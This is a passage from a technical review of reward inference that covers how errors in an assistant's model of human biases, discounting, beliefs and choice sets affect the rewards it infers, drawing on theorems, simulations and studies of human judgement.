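Hong and colleagues first simulated biased people on three small grids. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 3, which the assistant had to infer. A waypoint earned 1, lava squares trapped the person, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, so they headed for the distant goal even when the waypoint was much safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The assistant assumed both groups were noisily optimal.

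The KL divergence and the error in the inferred reward both grew with the bias. The reward error rose less than proportionally to the divergence, and it was small when the divergence was small. On one of the grids, both rose quickly as the false belief got worse. The divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person, was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief.

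The next tests used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the spacecraft sideways. Another set had not finished learning the game because the researchers cut their training short. The results had the same pattern as in the earlier tests.

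Finally, the researchers recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of the game and used behaviour cloning to train a model on the recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the cloned model to simulate the person. They started the assistant with a near-optimal player as its human model, then mixed in more and more of the clone. The reward error shrank as the assistant's human model got closer to the clone, and there was no sign that a small mismatch caused a large error.

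This result is encouraging, but the test was narrow. The error had to be small at the end of the process, where the assistant's model and the simulated person were the same, so the informative part is that the error changed smoothly along the way. Pooling 10 players into one model also removed the differences between them. In all of these experiments, the assistant had to infer only one number and was given everything else about the reward, including that there was a pad to land on.

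### When the reward could be anything

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop that restriction and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They also measure reward error differently, using a distance that ignores differences that never affect which policy is better, such as shaping and overall scale. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

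Suppose the assistant assumes one human model and the person actually follows another. Skalse and Abate call the assumed model ε-robust to this mismatch if it meets four conditions:

- Whenever the assumed model with one reward and the real person with another would produce the same policy, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
- Whenever two rewards give the same policy under the assumed model, they are at most ε apart.
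- The assumed model can produce every policy that the real person could.
- The two models are not identical.

They then show that the Boltzmann model tolerates a mismatch exactly when, for every reward the person might have, the person acts as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward at most ε away from it. Someone who is slightly mistaken about the task's objective could meet this condition. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar condition. If a nearby reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data.

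A wrong β also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it only rescales the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is the only mismatch that leaves the Boltzmann model's ranking completely intact. This assumes that the assistant knows the person's policy exactly.

The Boltzmann model tolerates more mismatch if the assistant only needs to find the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that it succeeds exactly when the person takes every action with some probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. A joystick user who presses the wrong way 40% of the time meets this condition, but one who does so 60% of the time doesn't. The model of a perfectly optimal person tolerates no mismatch by either standard.

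Their negative results concern three small errors:

A model is safe against small changes in the observed policy only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, such as the Boltzmann model, meets this condition. This is true for policy changes of any size above zero, and for any threshold ε below 1 beyond which rewards count as far apart. The theorem assumes an ordinary measure of distance between policies, and a set of possible rewards that includes every reward function of some fixed size.

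People with opposite weak preferences behave almost alike. With β set to 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. Ruling out small rewards doesn't prevent this, because large rewards can cancel out through shaping and leave only a weak preference.

A model that is unaffected by shaping, such as the optimal or Boltzmann model, is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the assistant's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's. This holds whichever of the two factors is used to judge the result. The environment need only have at least one state where the choice of action affects what happens next.

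**A wrong transition function.** The same limit of 0.5 applies if the assistant and the person disagree about the probability of any outcome. Suppose someone thinks the chance of winning a gamble is 50% when it is really 60%. They would treat a gamble that pays 10 for a win and costs 10 for a loss the same as one with the payments reversed, since both average zero at 50%. At the real probability, the first averages 2 and the second −2. The theorem covers any model that depends only on the average reward of each action, which again includes the optimal and Boltzmann models.

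### How the two results fit together

The dentist example shows how both sets of theorems can be true. The visit costs 90 and has a later benefit of 100. The person's discount factor is 0.9, so they value the visit at 0, and they value going home at 1. With β set to 1, they go home 73% of the time. The assistant knows the cost but has to infer the benefit, and it assumes a discount factor of 0.95.

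The assistant can explain the person's choices only if the visit is worth 0 at its own discount factor of 0.95, so it infers a benefit of 90 ÷ 0.95, or about 94.7. By Hong and colleagues' measure, this is a modest error of about 5%. But suppose that 0.9 reflects a short-sightedness that the person regrets, and that they would like to weigh their future at 0.95. At that discount factor, the visit is worth 5 with the true benefit, which makes it better than going home, but 0 with the inferred benefit, which doesn't. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the inferred reward is as wrong as it can be.

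If 0.9 is the right standard, the inferred benefit still gives the right answer, which is that the person should go home. This works because the assistant knows the cost. An assistant that had to infer both the benefit and the cost could explain the same behaviour with a visit that brings 95 now and costs 100 later. At 0.95 that visit is worth 0, as required, but at 0.9 it is worth 5, so the assistant would wrongly favour it over going home.

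The discount factors in this example differ by only 0.05, but the KL divergence is about 2.4 because the large costs and benefits magnify the difference. A small error in one of the model's settings can therefore cause a large error in its predictions, and Theorem 3 concerns the error in predictions.

| | Hong and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the human model | Average KL divergence in the states the person visits | Any mismatch, including tiny changes in policy, discount factor or transition function |
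| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Possible rewards | A family in which one reward fits best and both policies are strongly log-concave | Any reward function, in the main results |
| What the guarantee must cover | The average over possible datasets | Every possible reward, including the worst case |

The third row of the table explains much of the conflict. Shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so the log-probability of every action stays constant along that direction. Strong log-concavity requires curvature in every direction, so it can't hold if the reward could be anything. Theorem 3 therefore applies only where the designer has already ruled out the rewards that cause the problem in Skalse and Abate's proofs.

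Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier paper by Hong and colleagues, pointing out that most real problems don't have a single best-fitting reward and that the paper leaves open how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring distance between parameters, because two rewards with tiny values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

Their own measure has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much is at stake. Someone who barely prefers tea loses very little if the assistant brings coffee, yet the distance between the true and inferred rewards is still 1. Ignoring the stakes is sometimes right, though, because weak preferences and noisy choices look the same in the Boltzmann model. The assistant can't tell whether the person hardly cares or cares a lot and has trouble with the controls.

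Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a model fails if it goes wrong on a single pair of rewards, even if it works for most others. They suggest that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of the negative results, provided that the true reward is still among them.

Designers can use this distinction to judge which result applies to their system. A robot arm choosing between a tissue and a cup has few possible goals to consider, so a small error in its human model will usually still leave the right one ranked highest. An assistant that infers an open-ended reward function and then uses it in new situations has no comparable guarantee, even if it predicts the person's behaviour almost perfectly.

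A later paper on learning from comparisons, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), also gets a stable result by limiting the reward, in this case to a fixed set of parameters. The learner has an imperfect model of how the world changes, so its beliefs about the current situation are slightly off. The resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the average belief error, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to a quarter.

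### People who learn or know more than the assistant

Most of this theory assumes that a person's policy is fixed and that the assistant sees the same situation as the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the first assumption and studies how to infer a reward from someone who is still improving. According to the paper, earlier methods that learn a person's biases assume a fixed policy. Such methods would treat a beginner's early mistakes as lasting evidence about what the beginner wants.

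Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study records that leave out something the person knew. A doctor might choose a treatment because of a symptom that nobody entered in the patient's file. The choice was sensible, but in the data it looks like a mistake, and the reward inferred from it can be misleading. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. A designer can use it to check whether missing information could explain the behaviour before attributing it to a bias, although the behaviour alone can't prove which explanation is right.

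An assistant that knows the goal can still misjudge what the person believes. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses which facts to show someone making a prediction. If the correct weight for a fact is a and the person gives it a weight of h, the value of showing it is 2ah − h². In this setting, an accurate human model matters most for the people who are most mistaken. Suppose the correct weight is 1 and the person uses 0.9. If the algorithm misjudges the person's weight by 0.1, its estimate of the fact's value is off by at most 0.03. If the person uses −0.9 because they have the relationship backwards, the same misjudgement can put the estimate off by up to 0.39.

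## Experiments with simulated people

The theorems show that a wrong human model can do anything from no harm to complete reversal, but they don't show how much harm ordinary biases do. This is difficult to measure with real people because their true reward functions are unknown. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people doesn't solve the problem, since researchers would need to know how biases affect the answers. Researchers also can't choose which bias a volunteer has. People have a mixture of biases, and psychologists may not have discovered them all.

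Many researchers therefore simulate the person. They choose a reward function, write a program that pursues it in a biased way, and let the assistant learn from the program's behaviour. They can then compare the reward the assistant infers with the one they chose. They can also vary one bias at a time and generate thousands of demonstrations.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues build their simulated people from the Bellman update, a step that planning programs repeat to work out how much each state is worth:

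new V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of: sum over s′ of P(s′) × (r + γ × V(s′))

Here s′ is a possible next state, P(s′) is the probability that the action leads there, r is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the current estimate of a state's value. For each action, the program adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over the possible outcomes. It keeps the highest average as the state's new value. After enough repeats the values stop changing, and a rational person then takes the best action in every state. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

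There are two ways to make the person short-sighted. One is to lower γ, so that later rewards count for less. The other is to stop after h updates, so that the person ignores everything more than h steps away.

An optimistic person overestimates the chance of good outcomes:

believed P(s′) ∝ P(s′) × exp(ω × (r + γ × V(s′)))

The person is optimistic if ω (omega) is above zero and pessimistic if it is below zero. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 2 and an 80% chance of one worth nothing. With ω at 1, the person believes the chance of the good outcome is about 65%, so they value the action at 1.3 instead of 0.4.

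Someone with an illusion of control underestimates the role of chance:

believed P(s′) ∝ P(s′)ⁿ

When n is 2, a person whose moves go as intended 80% of the time believes that 94% of them do. As n rises, they become certain of the intended result. When n is below 1, they underestimate how often their moves go as intended, and at zero they think all the possible outcomes are equally likely.

Other changes produce noisy choices, an exaggerated fear of losses, or the inconsistency over time that Evans and colleagues studied. The method covers many biases with few parameters, but the simulated people all still plan, so it can't easily represent a habit that involves no planning.

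### Worse than not watching at all

Chan and colleagues first tested the assistant on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two states. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each state's reward had four possible levels, making 64 possible reward functions. The assistant watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, which ruled out approximation errors.

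The assistant's score was its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, averaged over many runs. A lower score is better. An assistant that learns nothing leaves the true reward at its starting probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

When the assistant used the Boltzmann model for everyone, with β set to 10, it did much worse than with the correct model. For some people, it did worse than if it had kept its starting probabilities. The type of bias mattered much less than whether the assistant modelled it correctly. The wrong model also made results much worse in a simulated driving task.

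Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose an assistant gives the true reward a probability of 50% in half of its runs and 1 in 10,000 in the other half. Its log loss is about 4.95, worse than if it had learned nothing, even though its guesses are much better than chance half the time. The result shows that the assistant was often confidently wrong, but not how much worse its help would have been.

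The high β may have caused some of that confidence. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, an assistant that assumed a β of 1 lost a lot of accuracy when people were much noisier than that, but little when they were more reliable. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the assistant was wrong only about β.

Ghosal and colleagues also examined why calibrating β helped with short-sighted people but not with optimistic ones. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was similar across rewards, so a value measured on one task worked on the next, whereas for optimistic people it varied from reward to reward. But even with a stable β and a good fit, the assistant couldn't tell which reward an extremely short-sighted simulated person was pursuing. The Boltzmann model could reproduce that person's behaviour almost perfectly, and about equally well with every reward the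 researchers tried.

The value of β also affects whether an assistant should ask people for demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is a choice among every possible route, so a careless one may reveal very little. A comparison offers only two routes, which the assistant can pick to be informative. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when people were noisy. An assistant that overestimates people's skill at demonstrating may therefore ask for demonstrations when comparisons would reveal more.

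Chan and colleagues' results are more encouraging about models that are only roughly right. Besides giving the assistant the wrong strength for a bias, they tested it with the wrong form of short-sightedness. The assistant assumed a low discount factor when the person looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round. In both cases it did much better than with the Boltzmann model. This suggests that a designer who knows people are short-sighted should model short-sightedness in some form, even without knowing which form is correct.

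### Options the person never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

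Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot a route past lava to a goal, using four grids. The person picked the best route from one set of options, while the robot believed they had picked from another. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch.

The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's mistake usually didn't change what it did. The averages were very different:

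| What the robot got wrong | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Both sets include the best route, but the robot leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both sets include the best route, but the robot adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Both sets include the best route, but each has options the other lacks | −0.001 |
| The person didn't have the best route, and the robot's set includes all their options and more | 0.228 |
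| The person didn't have the best route, and each set has options the other lacks | 2.059 |

The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad outcomes. The worst had a regret of 24.7, while reaching the goal was worth 2. In one example, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot believed that the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

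This complete reversal is less likely if the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, because the set then still contains the route they rejected, which is evidence that they dislike lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. The problem remains in cases like the shopper's, where only one bag was in view and the robot had no rejected option to learn from.

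The first two rows of the table cancel out because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the sets turns one robot's loss into the other's gain. The average is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. In practice, one mistake may be more common than the other, because a designer who can see every option on a screen can easily forget that the user can't.

People also overlook hazards. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues simulate drivers who plan well but ignore some objects. On a small grid, a driver who ignores ice drives straight over it, although a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time and may hit something. The researchers gave a standard inference method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. It could also adjust the discount factor, the rate of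 completely random choices, and β.

The fitted model did not reproduce the simulated driver's behaviour. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model's driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Unlike in the two-goal example, a designer who checked the model's predictions would see that something was wrong.

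Banerjee and colleagues' own method searches for the pattern of attention that best explains the driving. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered tendencies to overlook ice and traffic cones fairly well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually took account of parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving gave little evidence of those habits.

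### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that when the assistant had the correct model, some biased people revealed more about what they wanted than a perfectly rational person did. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. For example, suppose one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a person, and the alternative is worth nothing. A rational person takes the first action every time, so the assistant never learns how much it is worth. A Boltzmann-rational person with β at 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, and with enough observations the assistant can tell these apart.

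On the random problems, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses made the person easier to learn from than a rational one, for at least one strength of the bias. After 30 steps, the most informative people were optimists with ω at 3.16, followed by people with n at 0.1, who greatly underestimate their control over events. This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

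The results were similar on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards. A rational person near a hole steps away from it whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the assistant which one they prefer.

In the driving task, a simulated driver wanted to keep up speed while moving into the right-hand lane, which had two slower cars in it. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The driver planned a few steps ahead, took the first step and then planned again. The assistant knew exactly how many steps ahead the driver planned.

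| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four possible rewards, an assistant that learns nothing has a log loss of 1.386. By this measure, the assistant learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver merged between the two cars in much the same way under every reward. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared enough about it. For the driver who planned three steps ahead, the log loss is about what an assistant would get by narrowing the four rewards down to two.

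A second inference method, which looks for a single best-fitting reward, also did better with short-sighted drivers. When Chan and colleagues used its inferred rewards to plan a drive, the results scored 0.939 for the three-step driver, 0.981 for the five-step driver and 0.856 for the seven-step driver, where 1 is ideal. So even a poorly inferred reward led to fairly good driving in this task. The search started from the true reward, which made the test easier.

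Knowing the reward more exactly matters mainly when the task changes. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but they did not test this with real people. The approach would also require a precise model of the bias.

### Learning how a person plans

Since a designer can't know every user's biases in advance, an alternative is to learn them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that predicts what a person will do from a map and a reward function. The network's layers imitate repeated Bellman updates, but it learns the details from examples. Once the network could imitate a person's planning, the researchers froze it and adjusted a guess at the reward until its predictions matched what the person did.

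Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't rule out a person who consistently gets the opposite of what they want, so the researchers tried two additional assumptions, one at a time. One was that the assistant knows the person's reward in some tasks and can learn their planning from those. The other was that the person is close to optimal. In that case, the researchers first trained the network on simulated optimal people, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the biased person.

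The experiments tested both methods on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. The simulated people included an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two with inconsistent preferences over time, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version. Each method's score was the reward earned by planning with the reward function it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

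The next table averages Shah and colleagues' results over the six people without noise and the six with it.

| Human model | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on the person, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

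Learning how the person plans scored higher on average than either fixed assumption. It also did so when no rewards were known and the person was assumed to be near-optimal, scoring 85–86%. But because networks plan imperfectly, the learned models scored only about 86–87% for an optimal person, while an exact planner scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

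Their full results support that conclusion only for people without noise. The exact planner did better than the learned model for all six, even though it wrongly assumed that five of them acted optimally. The researchers suggest that assuming optimality often works on these grids because an assistant only needs to find out which reward the person ends up at. With noisy people, the exact planner's score fell below 10% in two cases, while the learned model never scored below 79%. An exact planner designed for noise might have done better.

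Starting from a near-optimal planner was essential when no rewards were known. Without that start, the network's score averaged 2.6%, even though it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves on new maps, more than any other method. The exact planner predicted only 26% of those moves but obtained 98% of the reward. Exact prediction is difficult because several moves are often equally good. Even so, a designer who chose a method by its predictions would have chosen one of the worst for learning what the person wanted.

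*Supervised Reward Inference* suggests that the weak point of Shah and colleagues' method was learning a planner and then working backwards through it to infer the reward. Its own method trains a network on the same kind of data, behaviour paired with known rewards, but predicts the reward directly from the behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it scored close to the maximum for every type of person and matched or beat their method in every case.

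The same approach worked in simulated robot-arm tasks. In one, the demonstrator reached for a point on the opposite side of the table from the real goal. The method could still infer the goal, because a consistent mistake is easy to reverse once there are examples of it. In another, the demonstrator gestured towards where an object should go without picking anything up. On a scale where 1 means the object is at the goal, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods scored zero or less.

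These results required 1,280 practice tasks with known rewards and up to 10,000 labelled states for each. In a harder version of the object-moving task, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.50 when the researchers cut the practice tasks to 80, and to 0.02 when they also cut the labels to 100 per task. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. Where the labelled states didn't cover everything the robot might do, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks, and the robot learned to pursue those instead of the goal.

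### Learning how a driver reacts

Missing data causes a different problem when the assistant's own actions affect what it can learn. In Swamy and colleagues' lane-merging task, the robot car does best by pulling in front of a driver who will make room. The researchers compared two ways of predicting that driver's behaviour.

The first is a reward-based model. It assumes that the driver wants to make progress, avoid other cars, stay in lane and drive smoothly, and it learns only how much weight the driver gives to each. It also assumes, unrealistically, that the driver knows the robot's plan. The second is a black-box model, a neural network that predicts the driver's movements from the robot's plan and the recent movements of both cars, without assuming that the driver wants anything.

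Both models were first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road. With no further data, the robot could already plan the merge using the reward-based model. Training had left that model with some weight on avoiding other cars, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot pulled in. The black-box model had no examples of the driver reacting to anyone, so it predicted that the driver would carry on regardless, and the robot using it waited for the driver to pass.

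Adding recordings in which the robot drove past at a constant speed didn't help the black-box model. The driver reacted only mildly in those recordings, and the model couldn't learn from them how the driver would react to a car cutting in. More surprisingly, letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either. The model predicted that the driver wouldn't make room, so the robot never tried to merge in front and never collected the examples of the driver making room that would have corrected the model.

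The black-box model improved only when the researchers added recordings of the robot making the ideal merge. It then performed about as well as the reward-based model but needed roughly ten times as much data. In practice, making such recordings would require already knowing the best plan, although recordings of people merging in front of one another might work instead. Deliberate exploration could also help, but on a real road the robot would have to cut in front of drivers to see what they do.

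The reward-based model did well partly by luck. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it could have got stuck in the same way if it had started with no weight on avoiding other cars and the data had shown no reactions. The model's main advantage was that once it had learned that drivers avoid other cars, it could apply this to a manoeuvre it had never seen.

### Why a wrong prediction can give a good plan

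Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the reward-based model's assumptions. One driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked and stopped when a car came close behind, and one tried to stay ahead of the robot. The reward-based model still did better than the black-box model when data were scarce. With enough of the right data, the black-box model matched it in most cases but didn't outperform it.

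With the aggressive driver, for example, the reward-based model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front. With an accurate prediction, the robot would have held back, because it planned only five steps ahead, and over five steps merging in front of such a driver earns less reward than holding back. Over the whole drive, however, merging earned more reward, so the wrong prediction happened to make up for the robot's short planning horizon.

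This doesn't make the model safe. The researchers wrote the reward function, and they warn that in other settings a wrong prediction could make poor planning even worse. But the result does show that a designer can't judge a human model by its predictions alone, because how well the assistant helps also depends on how it uses them.

Some tasks hardly test the human model. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions still had the driver moving aside, so they led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues chose the merging task because predicting the driver's reaction made a difference there. An assistant may therefore do well in a simulation because the task is easy rather than because its human model is good.

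### What simulated people leave out

In a simulation, a correct human model always exists, because the researchers wrote it. When Chan and colleagues' assistant assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it was using the same equation as the simulated person, with one number changed. Nobody has such an equation for a real person, so the closest available model could be much less accurate than any of the slightly wrong models in these experiments.

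Most simulated people also have one bias that never changes. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that human models need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Someone might be overconfident at work and cautious when driving, or become more careful after an accident. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but they accept that people's biases probably differ between tasks, which limits this assumption. A simulated person who never changes also can't adapt to the assistant, for example by exaggerating their movements when they notice it misunderstands them.

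Researchers choose how strong each simulated bias is, so simulations can show how the harm grows with the bias but not how much harm to expect. An extreme optimist may be useful for testing an algorithm even if hardly anyone is that optimistic. To estimate the typical harm, researchers would need to measure how common and how strong each bias is among the people who will use the system.

Making the surroundings more realistic doesn't solve this. Banerjee and colleagues also tested their method in 10 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The method reliably recovered the attention patterns of 215 drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The surrounding traffic followed the recordings, but the drivers were simulated using the same model of attention that the method assumed. *More Than Irrational* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its method infers how people with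 imperfect memories make decisions, and the paper acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do when their reward is known, an assistant can't use it to infer the correct reward. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong as a general rule, since their exact planner recovered useful rewards from several simulated people whose biases it didn't account for. But the argument suggests a way to test the model on real people, by giving them a known goal and comparing their behaviour with the model's predictions.

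## Tests against recorded human behaviour

Researchers test how well a human model fits real people by comparing it with recordings. Some recordings show what people did when their goal was known. Others show what observers concluded about someone else's goal, which is useful when nobody can check the true goal. No live assistant takes part in these tests, so a good result doesn't guarantee that an assistant using the model will help people better.

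### What observers conclude about a diner

Evans and colleagues modelled a person who may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and who discounts the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away keeps 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. The discount is steepest over the first few steps, so the value of a temptation rises quickly as the person gets close to it. The model applies the Boltzmann formula to the discounted values, so it also allows for random slips.

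In the full version of the doughnut-shop example, Alice takes the shortest path towards the vegetarian café but turns off into the doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop is slightly closer to where she starts, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers.

Discounting explains it as follows, using made-up numbers. Suppose k is 1 and, before discounting, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café is worth 20. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps from the start, the one on the way to the café is 6, and the café is 9. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is worth 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, and the café is worth 20 ÷ 10, or 2, so Alice heads for the café. Five steps later, the doughnut shop on the way is one step off and worth 5, while the café is four steps off and worth 4, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

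Alice is naive, meaning she expects her later self to share her present priorities. Beth has the same preferences but correctly predicts that she would give in. She therefore takes a route that avoids the shop and is one step longer, because its value of 20 ÷ 11, or 1.82, is still higher than that of the nearer doughnut shop.

An assistant can use the same reasoning to infer Alice's preferences from her route. With these distances and this k, and ignoring random slips, her route makes sense only if the café is worth between 1.67 and 2.5 times as much as the doughnuts. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues similarly implies that either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not much more.

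A false belief may also explain why Beth took the longer route. For example, if there is a closed noodle shop on that route, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The model gives each possible explanation a probability.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that the walker knew all the restaurants and had gone to the café twice before. They rated explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it highest. In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and these three kinds of explanation also scored highest under the model.

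The third experiment used the three trips described earlier, only one of which ended at the café. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. The margin of error was 7 points, so the human result is compatible with an even split. But it shows that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

All three experiments use human judgement as the standard, because the walkers were fictional and had no true preferences to recover. Observers can be wrong, as they were about habits in Gershman and colleagues' study, and a model that matched their judgements perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

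### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that models that assume people act mostly optimally can't explain why people lock themselves out of their houses or lose games of chess. It adds three kinds of mistake to inverse planning. A person may confuse their goal with a similar one, stop planning too early, or carry out an action they didn't intend.

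The study builds on *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which models a person as planning for a limited time, acting on the partial plan, and then planning again. Allowing for limited planning matters most when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose a player has one key and uses it on the nearest door, but the gem they want is behind a different door. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who wanted that gem would almost never make a move that puts it out of reach, so an assistant using that model infers that the player wanted something else. An assistant that allows for limited planning can infer that the player wanted the gem but didn't look far enough ahead.

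The 2021 study tested its model on two tasks. In *Doors, Keys & Gems*, a character in a grid puzzle collects keys to reach gems behind locked doors. In *Block Words*, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. People watched the character's moves and judged what it was trying to do. The correlation between their judgements and the model's was 0.87 on the first task and 0.86 on the second, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Overall the model matched people better than a Boltzmann model did, although it did slightly worse in some cases.

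An assistant needs more than a high correlation. If a model's probabilities were all twice as far from 50% as people's, the correlation would still be perfect, but an assistant that acts at 90% confidence would act too soon, when people's probability was only 70%.

Later models in this line of work keep the Boltzmann formula. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the simulated person still favours better actions according to β, but estimates their values with a limited amount of planning. These estimates can be wrong in the same direction every time, so the formula can now produce repeated mistakes as well as random ones. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), which still uses this approach, asked 60 people to infer goals and actions from scenes of an agent rearranging blocks. Its model's judgements had a correlation of 0.88 with theirs.

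In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) applied a similar idea to people's actions rather than observers' judgements. They assume that each person runs a planning procedure for a limited number of steps, and infer that number along with the person's goal. Their model did at least as well as the Boltzmann model at inferring destinations from routes, inferring intended meanings from people's words, and predicting the next move in human chess games. The inferred budgets also rose and fell with measures of players' skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they capture something real about how people plan.

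### Learning a habit from a few observations

A person's inferred budget carries over from one move to the next, so early moves help predict later ones. In the ordinary Boltzmann model, early moves don't change later predictions when the goal and β are known, so after the commuter has taken route A for four days, the model still predicts the shortest route.

Laidlaw and Dragan trace this to the form of the model. Applying the exponential to whole sequences of actions is mathematically the same as assuming that everyone follows one particular random policy, so there is nothing left to learn about the individual.

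Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential to policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

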